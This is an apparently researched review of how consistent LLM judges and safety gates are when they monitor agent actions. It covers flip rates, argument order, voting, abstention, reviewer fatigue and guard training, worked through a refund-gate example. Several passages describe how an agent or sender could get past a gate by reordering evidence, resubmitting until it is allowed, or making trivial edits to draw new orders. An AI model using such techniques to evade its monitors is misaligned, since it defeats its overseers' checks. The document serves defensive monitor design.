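| GPT-5.4 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 5.3 | 9.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 6.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Grok-4.1, with reasoning | 11.7 | 11.8 | 5.4 |

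According to the paper's summary, each model changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts, averaged over the three tests. For all nine models, adding the random string changed more verdicts than repeating the identical prompt, but by at most 4.6 percentage points. Swapping the order of the arguments changed no more than 6.4% of verdicts. The rates for order and repetition are not strictly comparable, because the repeated prompts did not contain the arguments.

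It is also unclear what the first two columns measure. A worked example in the paper calculates the share of individual runs whose verdict differs from the first, while a caption describes the rate of "any verdict change" across ten runs. If the caption is right, the figures are split rates, and two single runs would disagree less often than the table suggests.

Larger or newer models were not always more consistent. Claude Opus was more consistent than the cheaper Claude Sonnet in every test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent than Gemini 3 Flash with random strings and swapped arguments, but slightly less consistent on identical repeats. Sensitivity to argument order fell steadily from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but the rate of verdict changes on identical repeats rose from 4.6% to 6.4% before falling to 3.7%.

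Reasoning made the largest difference when the same prompt was repeated. Grok-4.1 changed 3.1% of its verdicts without reasoning and 11.7% with it, possibly because its output was longer. The difference was much smaller with swapped arguments, 4.1% against 5.4%. A team that turns on reasoning to make its monitor more accurate might therefore have to accept more variation between identical runs.

A judge that is consistent under these changes can still be argued out of its verdicts. Claude Opus was the most stable of the nine judges in the table, but it changed 44% of its verdicts when challenged over several turns and was the fourth easiest to persuade. This result matters for gates that let an agent contest a decision, though most gates give one verdict and accept no reply.

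### A tool-calling audit with a misleading ratio

*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* concludes that capability does not consistently predict stability, though it tested tool-calling models, not monitors. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.5 Flash attempted the same 150 tasks in ten identical runs at temperature zero, then five times with each of four small changes to the prompt, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools.

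The 70-billion-parameter Llama varied less than the 8-billion one between prompts but more between identical runs. Over the ten identical runs on 150 tasks, the outcome changed at least once on one task for the 8-billion model, three for the 70-billion model and four for Gemini. The difference between one task and three is too small to rank the two Llamas on consistency between identical runs.

The audit's best-known figure, that prompt changes produced 11 to 58 times as much variation as reruns, compares two different measures. It uses the standard deviation of the overall score for reruns, but the standard deviation of results on individual tasks for prompt changes. An average over 150 tasks varies much less than the result on one task. A fairer comparison would use the standard deviations for reruns of individual tasks, which the audit gives in its appendix. When the average score barely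 moves, the square of this task-level standard deviation is approximately the flip rate.

| Model | Flip rate, identical reruns | Flip rate, two prompt versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

On this basis, the standard deviation across prompt changes was between 1 and about 4.5 times that across reruns. For the larger Llama, rewording the prompt changed no more outcomes than rerunning it, so the excess flip rate was about zero, compared with 2.6 percentage points for the smaller Llama. The audit's results are therefore more consistent with the experiments on swapped answers than its conclusion suggests, although two Llamas from different releases cannot establish a trend.

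### Other differences between the models

The 27-billion-parameter gate split less often than the 375-billion-parameter one, but they came from different developers. Models from different families differ in training data and methods as well as strength, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. The two Qwen gates in the same experiment are a closer match. The 27-billion-parameter one was far more consistent than the 9-billion-parameter one, but it was also a newer release (Qwen3.8 instead of Qwen3.5), and either difference could explain the gap.

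Settings can differ between models even when the experimenter tries to hold them constant. Some models do not accept a temperature setting, and *Jagged Judges* ran those at their default. Such a model could look less consistent than one at temperature zero even if its probabilities were no closer to a tie. Norman and colleagues set the temperature to zero and tried to turn off reasoning so that all judges would work under similar conditions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro kept a reasoning budget of 128 tokens while GPT-5.4 had none. Comparing those two models therefore partly compares their settings, and neither result shows how the models behave with their usual amount of reasoning.

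Models also differ in the servers they run on. Shaik and colleagues controlled their own hardware, and all four of their judges had a repeat floor of zero on the sample they checked. Hosted judges often have higher floors, but a customer cannot tell how much of the variation comes from the model and how much from the provider's batching. *Judged in Company* (2026), which studies judges that grade several items in one prompt, ran identical prompts on two types of GPU and found that 0.4% to 2.8% of the decisions changed. A difference of one or two points between the repeat floors of two hosted models could easily come from the hardware.

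The choice of cases can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Jagged Judges*, the average share of verdicts that changed on identical repeats ranged from zero, for scoring how much a political answer hedged, to 9.0%, for one of the safety tasks. The researchers had selected borderline cases for most tasks. When they replaced one such set with an ordinary sample, the share of verdicts that changed after repeated mild doubt fell from 28.0% to 19.6%. They did not report the same comparison for identical repeats, but borderline cases probably raise that rate too.

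A test set can also hide a stronger model's advantage in consistency. Suppose a stronger gate is certain about half of the 20 refunds that the shop's present gate is uncertain about. On the original 100 proposals, its flip rate is half as high. On a test set of only the ten refunds that both gates are uncertain about, both have a flip rate of 42%. An evaluator who chose those ten to make the test demanding would wrongly conclude that the stronger model was no more consistent.

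For agents, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* found that task ambiguity affected consistency more than the choice of model did. Clear and ambiguous tasks differed by about three quarters of a standard deviation, while the differences between models were not statistically significant on the main consistency measure. The paper recommends clarifying the task before switching models. The shop could do the same by stating in its policy whether a leak in the fifth week counts as a fault. That would remove the uncertainty for every gate that reads the policy correctly, whether its model is strong or weak.

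### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested several sizes of one model family on agent actions, both repeating identical inputs and reordering the evidence. Bounite and Iklassov came closest, but their seven gates differ in family, size and release. Comparable measurements for the strongest models of late 2026 also seem to be missing.

Such an experiment would need at least four model sizes from the same release, with similar training, run on hardware the researchers control. Each model would judge the same saved agent actions, some clearly safe, some clearly unsafe and some borderline. People should choose the borderline cases before any model sees them. If the researchers picked cases on which the smallest model gave inconsistent verdicts, the selection alone would make that model look unstable.

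Bounite and Iklassov's 98 proposals would be too few to compare two good gates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between flip rates of 7% and 3%, a study would need roughly 460 actions if each model size judged every action once in each of two orders. With 500 actions, five evidence orders and five sampling seeds per order, each model would give 12,500 verdicts. Running four sizes with and without reasoning would take 100,000 verdicts, about 1.4 times the 70,080 responses Larsen collected for his study of refusals.

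The five runs of each order would give a coarse estimate of how likely each model is to block each action. The researchers could then check the two premises separately. If the first is true, larger models should have a blocking probability near 0 or 1 for a greater share of actions, and comparing the clear and borderline cases would show where that share grows. If the second is true, each of those probabilities should stay near the same extreme when the evidence is reordered. A larger model might pass only one of these tests, so the shop would need both to know whether paying for it would reduce random variation, sensitivity to layout or both.

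## Consistent verdicts and correct verdicts

A larger model might repeat its verdict on each refund, whatever the seed or the order of the evidence, and still get many of the verdicts wrong. In measurement theory, an instrument is reliable if repeated measurements give the same reading, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A gate that allows every action has a flip rate of zero under any seed, order or wording, but it misses every unsafe action.

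In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) test validity in two ways. A judge's verdict must stay the same after an edit that doesn't affect the right answer, and must change after a small edit that does. In the kettle example, the shop could rephrase the customer's complaint, which should not affect the verdict, and then move the request from day 34 to day 20, which should change the verdict from a block to an approval. The researchers ran both tests on the related task of deciding whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, and human annotators confirmed which edits changed the right answer. The seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Averaging the two results would hide this problem, because a judge that never changes its verdict and one that changes it after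 every edit would both score 50%.

Monitors of agents can also be consistently wrong. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested guardrails on 24 situations in which new information makes a normally cautious action dangerous. In one, a process has overwritten more than 4,000 files in 90 seconds, and the agent proposes to log the event and wait for the engineer on call. Standard guardrails missed hazards of this kind and gave identical verdicts in all three runs. A judge that saw the same information about the system as the agent caught all 24. This suggests that the guardrails lacked information, which running them again would not have supplied.

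In *PASTABench* (2026), seven open models monitored 1,139 agent trajectories eight times each, with different seeds. For every model, the rate of interventions that came too early exceeded the rate of late ones by at least 29 percentage points, so this error was highly repeatable. Most scores had a standard deviation below one point, but a monitor with a flip rate of 20% would still have a standard deviation of only about 0.9 points in a score averaged over 1,139 trajectories.

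A second judge can reveal errors that rerunning the first does not. Ayyagari checked 15 expected rankings of one chat model above another. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs, but only eight held for every judge that assessed them.

Agreement between judges does not prove that their verdicts are correct either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three language-model judges rated the quality of legal reasoning. On one criterion, they agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the average human rating, at 0.16 to 0.33. The judges evidently shared a standard that the annotators did not. But because the annotators disagreed so much, their average is a noisy benchmark, and even a good judge's ratings would not have correlated strongly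 with it.

### What flips prove about errors

If each action has one right verdict, then whenever two runs of a monitor disagree about an action, at least one of them is wrong. A flip rate of 8.4% therefore means that the two runs together make at least 8.4 errors per 100 actions, an average error rate of at least 4.2% per run. Two runs can also agree on a wrong verdict, so consistency does not prove that a monitor is right.

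The same result follows from the probabilities. If a gate blocks an action with probability p, its error rate on that action is 1 − p if blocking is right and p if allowing is right, so it is at least min(p, 1 − p). The product p(1 − p) is the smaller of the two probabilities multiplied by the larger, and the larger is at most 1. Hence

error rate ≥ min(p, 1 − p) ≥ p(1 − p) = ½ × flip rate

and averaging over all actions preserves the inequality.

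The shop's gate must have an error rate above 4.2%. It blocks each of 20 of the 100 proposals with probability 0.7, so even if blocking is right for all 20, it gets 30% of those verdicts wrong on average, or 6% of the total. An evaluator with many runs can calculate this minimum directly by averaging the share of minority verdicts across all proposals. The true error rate may be far higher, since the gate could also be wrong about any of the 80 proposals that it always decides the same way.

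*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this reasoning to systems whose answers people cannot easily check. The chess engine Leela plays better than any human, but rotating or mirroring some positions, which should make no difference, changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. When two estimates differ that much, at least one is badly wrong. Letting the engine search eight times as many moves reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

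The argument also applies when the layout changes, as long as the correct verdict stays the same. Bounite and Iklassov had no correct answers to compare with, but their flip rates for reordered evidence still give a minimum error rate. Qwen3.5-9B's flip rate of 47% means that on average at least 23.5% of its decisions were wrong, and Qwen3.8-27B's rate of 7% gives a minimum of 3.5%. These calculations need the raw flip rate because subtracting the repeat floor would remove random flips, which are also errors.

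A judge with a low minimum error rate can still be inaccurate. At temperature zero, Ayyagari's full experiment found flip rates of 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of chat comparisons. The corresponding minimum error rates are about 2.5% and 0.07%, but Claude Haiku could be the less accurate judge. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) notes in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that the argument for a minimum error rate fails if the question has no right answer.

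### When unsafe actions are rare

Most of an agent's actions are harmless, so two runs of a monitor can agree almost all the time while disagreeing about most of the dangerous ones. Suppose a monitor judges 1,000 actions twice and flags ten each time, with only five flagged in both runs. The runs disagree on ten actions and so agree on 99%, but half of the flags in each run are missing from the other.

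Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If P is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected from two unrelated runs with the same numbers of flags, then

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Here C is 0.01² + 0.99² = 0.9802, so kappa is 0.0098 / 0.0198, or about 0.49. If the two runs had no flags in common, they would still agree on 98% of actions, but kappa would be −0.01.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports how well Gemini 3 Flash agreed with human annotators when it looked for violations by coding agents. Its kappa was 0.85 for violations that involved reading files, but −0.01 for damage to the system environment and −0.02 for excessive use of resources, both of which were rare. The paper attributes the negative values to a known weakness of kappa, that a few disagreements about rare cases can lower it sharply. Kappa does have this weakness, but a judge that missed every rare violation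 would get the same result, and that would be a serious failure for a monitor.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the monitor flagged 500 of the 1,000 actions in each run and the runs again disagreed on ten, kappa would be 0.98 instead of 0.49, even though the flip rate would be the same. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports plain agreement alongside chance-corrected measures. Other reliability statistics have a similar weakness. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) calculated a standard coefficient of internal consistency for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and got 0.5223. Error-free verdicts got 0.5231, so the coefficient reflected the set of answers being scored and measured almost nothing about the judge.

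Neither agreement nor kappa distinguishes flips on unsafe actions from flips on safe ones. The table shows two hypothetical monitors that both produce the pattern above, with ten flags per run, five of them shared across runs.

| | First monitor | Second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between runs | 99% | 99% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Unsafe actions among the 1,000 | 15 | 5 |
| Flip rate on unsafe actions | 67% | 0% |
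| Flip rate on safe actions | 0% | 1% |
| Misses per run | 5 of 15 | 0 of 5 |
| False alarms per run | 0 of 985 | 5 of 995 |

The first monitor lets a third of the unsafe actions through in each run, while the second interrupts only a few harmless ones. An evaluator should therefore report flip rates separately for safe and unsafe actions, which requires correct labels and enough unsafe actions to estimate their flip rate.

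The direction of the flips also matters, particularly after a change to the model or the prompt. If eight verdicts on unsafe actions change after an upgrade, the flip rate is the same whether the new version catches four that the old one missed and misses four that it caught, or misses all eight.

Comparing a judge with human labels raises the same difficulty. In a small pilot reported in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) had a language model grade 54 outputs. On safety risk, the model matched his provisional labels less often than a judge that always gave the most common label would have, and it matched none of his labels on the outputs he considered risky.

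### Actions on which people disagree

If the policy supports either decision in a case like the kettle refund, a monitor can flip between them without making an error. Weng and colleagues therefore count flips on clear cases as failures but accept that some flips on ambiguous cases may reflect real uncertainty.

O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, studied such cases in the moderation of posts on Reddit, where both of them work. They asked a model whether a proposed decision to approve or remove a post followed from the written rules, and whether the rules could also support the opposite decision. In a random sample of about 27,000 decisions, the model rated the opposite decision as also supportable in 18.3%. Among posts that moderators had removed and an automated system had approved, it rated about 80% of the approvals as defensible. They conclude that scoring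 a system by its agreement with moderators counts many valid decisions as errors. The evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was both the system and its auditor in at least part of the study. Ratings by 121 people correlated with the model's (0.66), but they covered only 30 cases.

To test how temperature affects stability, the same study had the auditor assess 100 contested decisions 1,000 times each at four temperatures. At the lowest, 0.1, the decisions to approve or remove never changed, but the auditor's ratings of whether the rules supported them were unstable in half the cases, with the most common rating appearing in fewer than 80% of runs. O'Herlihy and Català infer that reasons can vary while actions stay the same.

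However, their formal description makes the decision a fixed input to the auditor. If that is accurate, the decision could not have changed between runs. But in 44 of the 100 cases, the auditor itself called the same decision indefensible in more than 10% but fewer than 90% of runs, so two runs would disagree more than 18% of the time on each of those cases. At a temperature of 1, the same was true of 57 cases. The researchers had chosen half of the cases because they were already known to be unstable, so verdicts on ordinary decisions would probably vary less.

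On borderline actions, an operator can let the gate's verdict flip between runs, have the gate abstain, or make it give the same verdict every time. The one argument for flipping is that a gate that blocks 70% of the time might mirror the division of opinion among experts. But each customer gets only one decision, and two customers with the same leaking kettle could get different ones. Flipping also rewards repeated attempts. If the agent can submit the refund three times, the chance that the gate allows it at least once is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

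When the gate abstains, the case goes to a person, who can ask the customer for a photograph or decide what the shop's policy should mean. This takes the reviewer's time, but it makes sense when a wrong decision would be costly or hard to reverse. A gate that always answers "ask" for the kettle is also perfectly consistent, and the shop can learn from that answer that its policy is unclear. Reynolds similarly treats disagreement between evaluators as a sign that a test item or its instructions may need attention, rather than as noise to average out.

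A consistent standard treats like cases alike and lets customers know what to expect, but the shop has to choose that standard. Fixing the seed and the layout would make the verdict on this kettle repeatable without establishing any rule, and a customer with a nearly identical complaint might still get the opposite answer. A clearer policy helps more. Given only the titles of one community's rules, O'Herlihy and Català's auditor flagged 18.2% of 37,286 cases as ones where the rules could support either decision. Brief descriptions and examples reduced this to 8.8%, and the full text with exceptions to 7.4%. They defend some vagueness as deliberate, because it lets moderators handle situations nobody foresaw. For a small refund that comes up every week, the shop could reasonably write a rule and keep abstention for unusual cases.

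### When the text changes

A monitor can also lose accuracy on kinds of text its developers did not test. The evidence comes from a related task, judging whether a chat model's response is harmful. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) compared four safety judges on 100 responses before and after changes in writing style. Human annotators labelled both versions almost identically, but with one style, one judge's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, while another's did not rise. Only 50 of the responses were harmful, so the increase was 12 more misses, and the judges were small models that are now old.

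*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on models' responses to harmful requests. On average, the judges were only slightly more accurate than chance, and their accuracy varied with the model that wrote the response, the way the request was made and the topic. For some kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. The sample was unusually hard because it contained only responses that another automated judge had called harmful. Ordinary traffic includes many plain refusals, which are much easier to classify.

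A similar shift could happen if the shop replaced the model behind its support agent, because the gate would receive messages and proposals in an unfamiliar style. It might miss more improper refunds than before even if its flip rate across repeated runs stayed the same, so the shop would need newly labelled cases to detect the increase.

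## Repeated votes, fixed orders and abstention

The shop cannot rewrite its policy for every borderline refund, so it also needs more consistent verdicts on the cases the policy leaves open. The easiest remedy is to fix the sampling seed and the prompt layout and ask the monitor once. This makes verdicts repeatable but hides how borderline a case like the kettle refund is. The alternatives require extra model calls, a reviewer's time, a training run or an engineer's work.

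### One standard order

Software can sort the parts of each evidence file, for example by name, before the model reads them. Otherwise, whoever assembles a request to a gate may also choose the order of its evidence, and Bounite and Iklassov treat that party as a possible attacker who wants an action allowed. Such an attacker would have had many opportunities in their test of seven gates. In the standard order, K2-Horizon-375B blocked or asked the user about eight proposals, but it allowed six of them in at least one random order. Mistral-Nemo-12B blocked or asked about 58 and allowed 47 of them in some other order, although its standard answer for most of the 47 was to ask rather than block. Once software sorts the file, the sender's order has no effect, and the gate still needs only one call.

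However, the sorted order is arbitrary. For 2% to 48% of the proposals, depending on the gate, the decision in the sorted order differed from the one most other orders gave. The rate was 3% for Qwen3.8-27B and 26% for Llama-3.1-8B. On these proposals the gate gives its unusual answer every time, so rerunning it in the same order would never reveal the problem. A fixed order is therefore safest for a gate that has already proved stable in a test with many orders.

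### The arithmetic of majority votes

The shop could also ask its gate several times with different seeds and follow the majority. If each vote is right with probability p and the votes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

where the first term covers three right votes and the second covers exactly two. For p = 0.7, this is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. For p = 0.3, it is 0.216. Voting therefore helps on cases that the gate usually gets right, and makes its errors more consistent on cases that it usually gets wrong.

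The gate blocks the kettle refund in 70% of runs. The table shows how voting affects that case, depending on which verdict is right.

| Votes | Chance of a block | Flip rate | Error rate if blocking is right | Error rate if allowing is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 42.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 33.9% | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 27.3% | 16.3% | 83.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 17.8% | 9.9% | 90.1% |
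| 21 | 97.4% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 97.4% |

It takes 21 calls to reduce the flip rate on this close case to about 5%. Clearer cases need far fewer calls. If the gate blocks an action in 95% of runs, three votes reduce the flip rate from 9.5% to 1.4%.

Majority voting over repeated passes helped in *Mind the Gap* (2026), which tests a guard for online organisations whose members vote on proposals that then run as code. The guard checks whether each proposal's code matches its description. On 144 labelled proposals, a single pass caught 93.2% of the malicious ones and a majority vote over three passes caught 97.7%. Five or seven passes caught no more. The whole gain came from two borderline proposals, so it is weak evidence about how much voting helps in general. Each pass cost 1.6 cents, and three passes run in parallel took about as long as one.

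### Votes that share errors

The formula assumes that a judge has the same chance of being right on every case. In practice, a judge gets some cases right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. New seeds give independent draws, but on a case where the judge is right only 5% of the time, three draws will nearly always produce a wrong majority. Across a test set, errors are therefore correlated, so if one vote on a case is wrong, the others probably are too.

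Yang and colleagues measured this correlation in a related task, where judges compare two answers. On LLMBar, the set of deliberately misleading pairs, the correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 between votes from the same Qwen3 model and 0.664 to 0.706 between votes from the same MiniMax model. The weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a total gain of about eight of the 419 pairs. Some of that gain may come from a difference in temperature rather than from voting, because the one-vote figure matches the judge's accuracy in the main test, which used a temperature of 0.1, while the juries used 0.7.

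The researchers predicted a jury's accuracy with a beta-binomial model, which gives each case its own probability q of a correct vote. Across cases, q averages to the judge's overall accuracy p, and the correlation ρ sets how much q varies. If ρ is 0, q equals p on every case and the simple formula holds. If ρ is 1, every q is either 0 or 1, and additional votes change nothing. Between these extremes, q follows a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1. For a judge with 70% accuracy, the model predicts that three votes will give an accuracy of 78.4% when ρ is 0, 71.4% when it is 0.5, and 70.01% when it is 0.95.

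Compared with assuming independence, the correction reduced the median error in predicted jury accuracy from 7.8 to 0.8 percentage points on LLMBar and from 9.3 to 0.4 on PandaLM.

The same model gives the flip rate between two votes as 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). With an accuracy p of 46.3% and a correlation ρ of 0.95, two votes would disagree on only 2.5% of pairs. Repeated voting would therefore change very few of this judge's answers, even though more than half of them are wrong.

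An operator might hope that models from different companies make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that juries of mixed families also did worse than independent judges would have. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for nine models from seven families. Each model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

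n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The number of effective votes would stay below 1/0.391, or about 2.6, no matter how many such judges the panel added. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items and its best member on 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Weighting the votes by accuracy or by estimated error patterns closed at most 11% of the gap. Human annotators had disagreed on many of the items, so some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings. But Kohli also found only 2.0 effective votes on RewardBench, which compares chat answers.

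Stronger models may share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench. The models' average accuracy was 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they provided only 1.4 effective votes. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the benchmark's labels, since three accurate judges would all contradict a wrong label. On a second set of comparisons, which concerned safety, the majority vote was right on 68.0% of pairs, below the models' average individual accuracy of 71%.

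Leading models and small open models had few errors in common, with an average correlation of 0.07 on RewardBench. A panel of six leading and five small models reached 71.3% on the safety comparisons, the best result of any combination tested. On RewardBench it reached 91.5%, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Adding the small models reduced the correlation between the panel's errors, but the small models were wrong more often.

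Flips caused by policy wording overlap less between models than these errors do. For every pair of judges that Weng and colleagues compared, both judges flipped on less than 20% of the trajectories where at least one did. A mixed panel might therefore cancel out some of the effects of wording, even if it cannot correct shared mistakes. Weng and colleagues leave to future work the related idea of combining verdicts from several equivalent policy wordings.

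### Agreement across three orders

Bounite and Iklassov propose a remedy they call a stripped gate. It also makes three calls, but presents the evidence in a different order each time. The gate returns a decision only if all three answers agree. Otherwise it abstains, and the operator denies the action or sends it to a person.

The operator sets the three orders using secret keys. For each key, software computes a number from the key and the content of each part of the file, then sorts the parts by that number. The same evidence always produces the same three orders, however the sender arranged it. If the model is deterministic, the decision is also the same.

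The keys have to stay fixed between submissions. Suppose a gate allows the kettle refund in 30% of orders. If each submission gets three new random orders, the chance that all three allow the refund is 0.3³, or 2.7%, and an agent that submits it 20 times has a 42% chance of at least one approval. With fixed keys, all 20 submissions get the same three orders. An agent that can make trivial edits to the evidence could still obtain new orders, and the stripped gate does not prevent this.

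Requiring all three orders to agree reduces contradictions much more than a majority vote does. If the gate blocks the refund in 70% of orders, three orders all block it with probability 0.343 and all allow it with probability 0.027. The gate abstains in the remaining 63% of cases. Two operators with different keys would reach opposite decisions with probability 2 × 0.343 × 0.027, or 1.9%. The probability is 34% for majorities of three and 42% for single calls.

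The researchers reused the recorded decisions on the 98 proposals to estimate the effect on real gates. For each proposal, they drew two separate sets of orders 500 times and counted a conflict whenever the two sets led to different decisions. Abstentions did not count as conflicts.

| Gate | One order: conflicts | Majority of three: conflicts | Majority of three: abstentions | All three agree: conflicts | All three agree: abstentions |
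|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8% | 4% | 1% | 0% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26% | 17% | 1% | 1% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 28% | 10% | 1% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 28% | 1% | 1% | 57% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 39% | 28% | 1% | 2% | 57% |

Three votes can also fail to produce a majority, because the gates could answer allow, block or ask. For the three most stable gates, majority voting leaves conflicts on 2% to 5% of proposals with almost no abstentions, so an operator can reasonably choose either majority voting or requiring agreement. The four weaker gates do badly under both rules, with conflicts on at least 17% of proposals under majority voting and abstentions on at least 38% when agreement is required. Using five orders instead of three raised Mistral-Nemo-12B's abstention rate to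 80%.

A live test with Llama-3.1-8B confirmed that the sender's order no longer affected the stripped gate's results. The researchers submitted each of 98 proposals in two random orders. The stripped gate gave the same result in both orders for every proposal, while the model changed its decision on 41 when asked directly. The stripped gate abstained in about half of its decisions.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found a similar contrast on a related task, question answering by agents. Taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed improved it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but they then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. On 5.5% to 10% of tasks, the agents consistently gave the same wrong answer. Requiring agreement cannot catch such errors, and the stripped gate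 has the same weakness.

An operator can also require unanimous votes for only one of the verdicts. Suppose a monitor flags an unsafe action 90% of the time and a safe one 2% of the time, with independent votes. If one flag out of three stops the action, the monitor misses 0.1% of unsafe actions and raises false alarms on 5.9% of safe ones. If three flags are required, false alarms almost disappear but misses rise to 27%. Anthropic's two-stage monitor blocks an action only when both stages flag it, which likewise reduces false alarms but increases misses. Correlated votes would make both effects smaller than in this example.

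### What abstention costs

In OpenAI's illustration of its gate, 720 of 10,000 actions needed a review. At the abstention rates above, between 36 and 468 of those 720 would go to a person. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 1 to 16 hours.

Reviewers also become less careful as they review more cases. In the Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. These figures come from a company that was arguing for its own monitor, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. They still suggest that a gate that abstains on 65% of cases could send a reviewer so many that the reviewer approves nearly all of them.

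People may pay more attention to fewer, more important questions. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans. Users probably reject many of the plans because of the approach rather than safety, so the comparison is only suggestive. An abstention gives the reviewer more information if it includes the conflicting answers and the gate's reasons for each.

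Denying the action instead requires no reviewer. When Anthropic's monitor blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue. A person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and if no user is present, the process ends. This works for coding, where there is often another way to do the task. A customer with a faulty kettle has no other way to get a refund, so the shop would be refusing some people money it owes them.

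### Training guards to ignore wording

Training can make the model itself more consistent without extra calls during use. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tried this with guard models that score chat replies from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). One guard gave 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", although both are harmless refusals. The researchers had a language model paraphrase each reply and check that the meaning had not changed. They then computed a target score from the guard's own scores for the paraphrases and trained the guard to give every version that score.

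When the training target was the average score, the guards drifted towards calling everything safe, which reduced flips but also accuracy. The researchers therefore chose a target according to the spread of the scores. If a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, they used the 25th percentile so that these outliers would not raise the target. If a few scored much less safe, they used the 75th percentile. In all other cases, they used about the 40th.

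With this method, accuracy on a separate set of labelled replies rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points for five of the six guards and barely changed for the other. The average share of replies whose label flipped under at least one paraphrase fell from 27.9% to 9.1% for the larger Granite Guardian and from 44.5% to 24.7% for the larger Llama Guard. These averages give equal weight to three groups of replies, those the guard first scored as clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe, so they are not the share of all replies that flipped. Before training, the larger Llama Guard's rates for the three groups were 50%, 83% and 0.25%.

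Greater consistency did not always make a guard useful. The smaller ShieldGemma's average flip rate fell from 35.0% to 6.5%, but its accuracy was still only 49%. The training targets come from the guard's own scores, so the training cannot correct an error that the guard makes on every paraphrase.

The benefits also carried over only partly to styles the guards had not seen in training, such as legalese and pirate talk. Among replies the guards first scored as clearly safe, the flip rate rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for the larger Llama Guard and from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger Granite Guardian. A version of this training for agent monitors would have to paraphrase policies or reorder evidence instead of rewording replies. Weng and colleagues propose such training for policy wording but have not tested it.

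### Replacing the model with a fixed rule

Ordinary software can compare the delivery date with today's date and block a refund after day 30. Such a rule gives the same answer to the same data, whatever the seed, the prompt's layout or the wording of the policy. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed the requirements in three agent benchmarks and judged that code could enforce 93 of 126 (74%), including 42 of 51 in τ²-bench. Simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it, were enough for 88 of those 93. A language model generated the policy for one of the three benchmarks, so the overall share may not be typical of real companies.

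Code could not enforce requirements about tone, made-up information or common-sense interpretation. For example, agents in τ²-bench must not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it, and software cannot easily recognise every way of asking. A company could instead use a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the user types the word "compensation". This rule would be perfectly consistent, but it would deny compensation to users who ask in other words.

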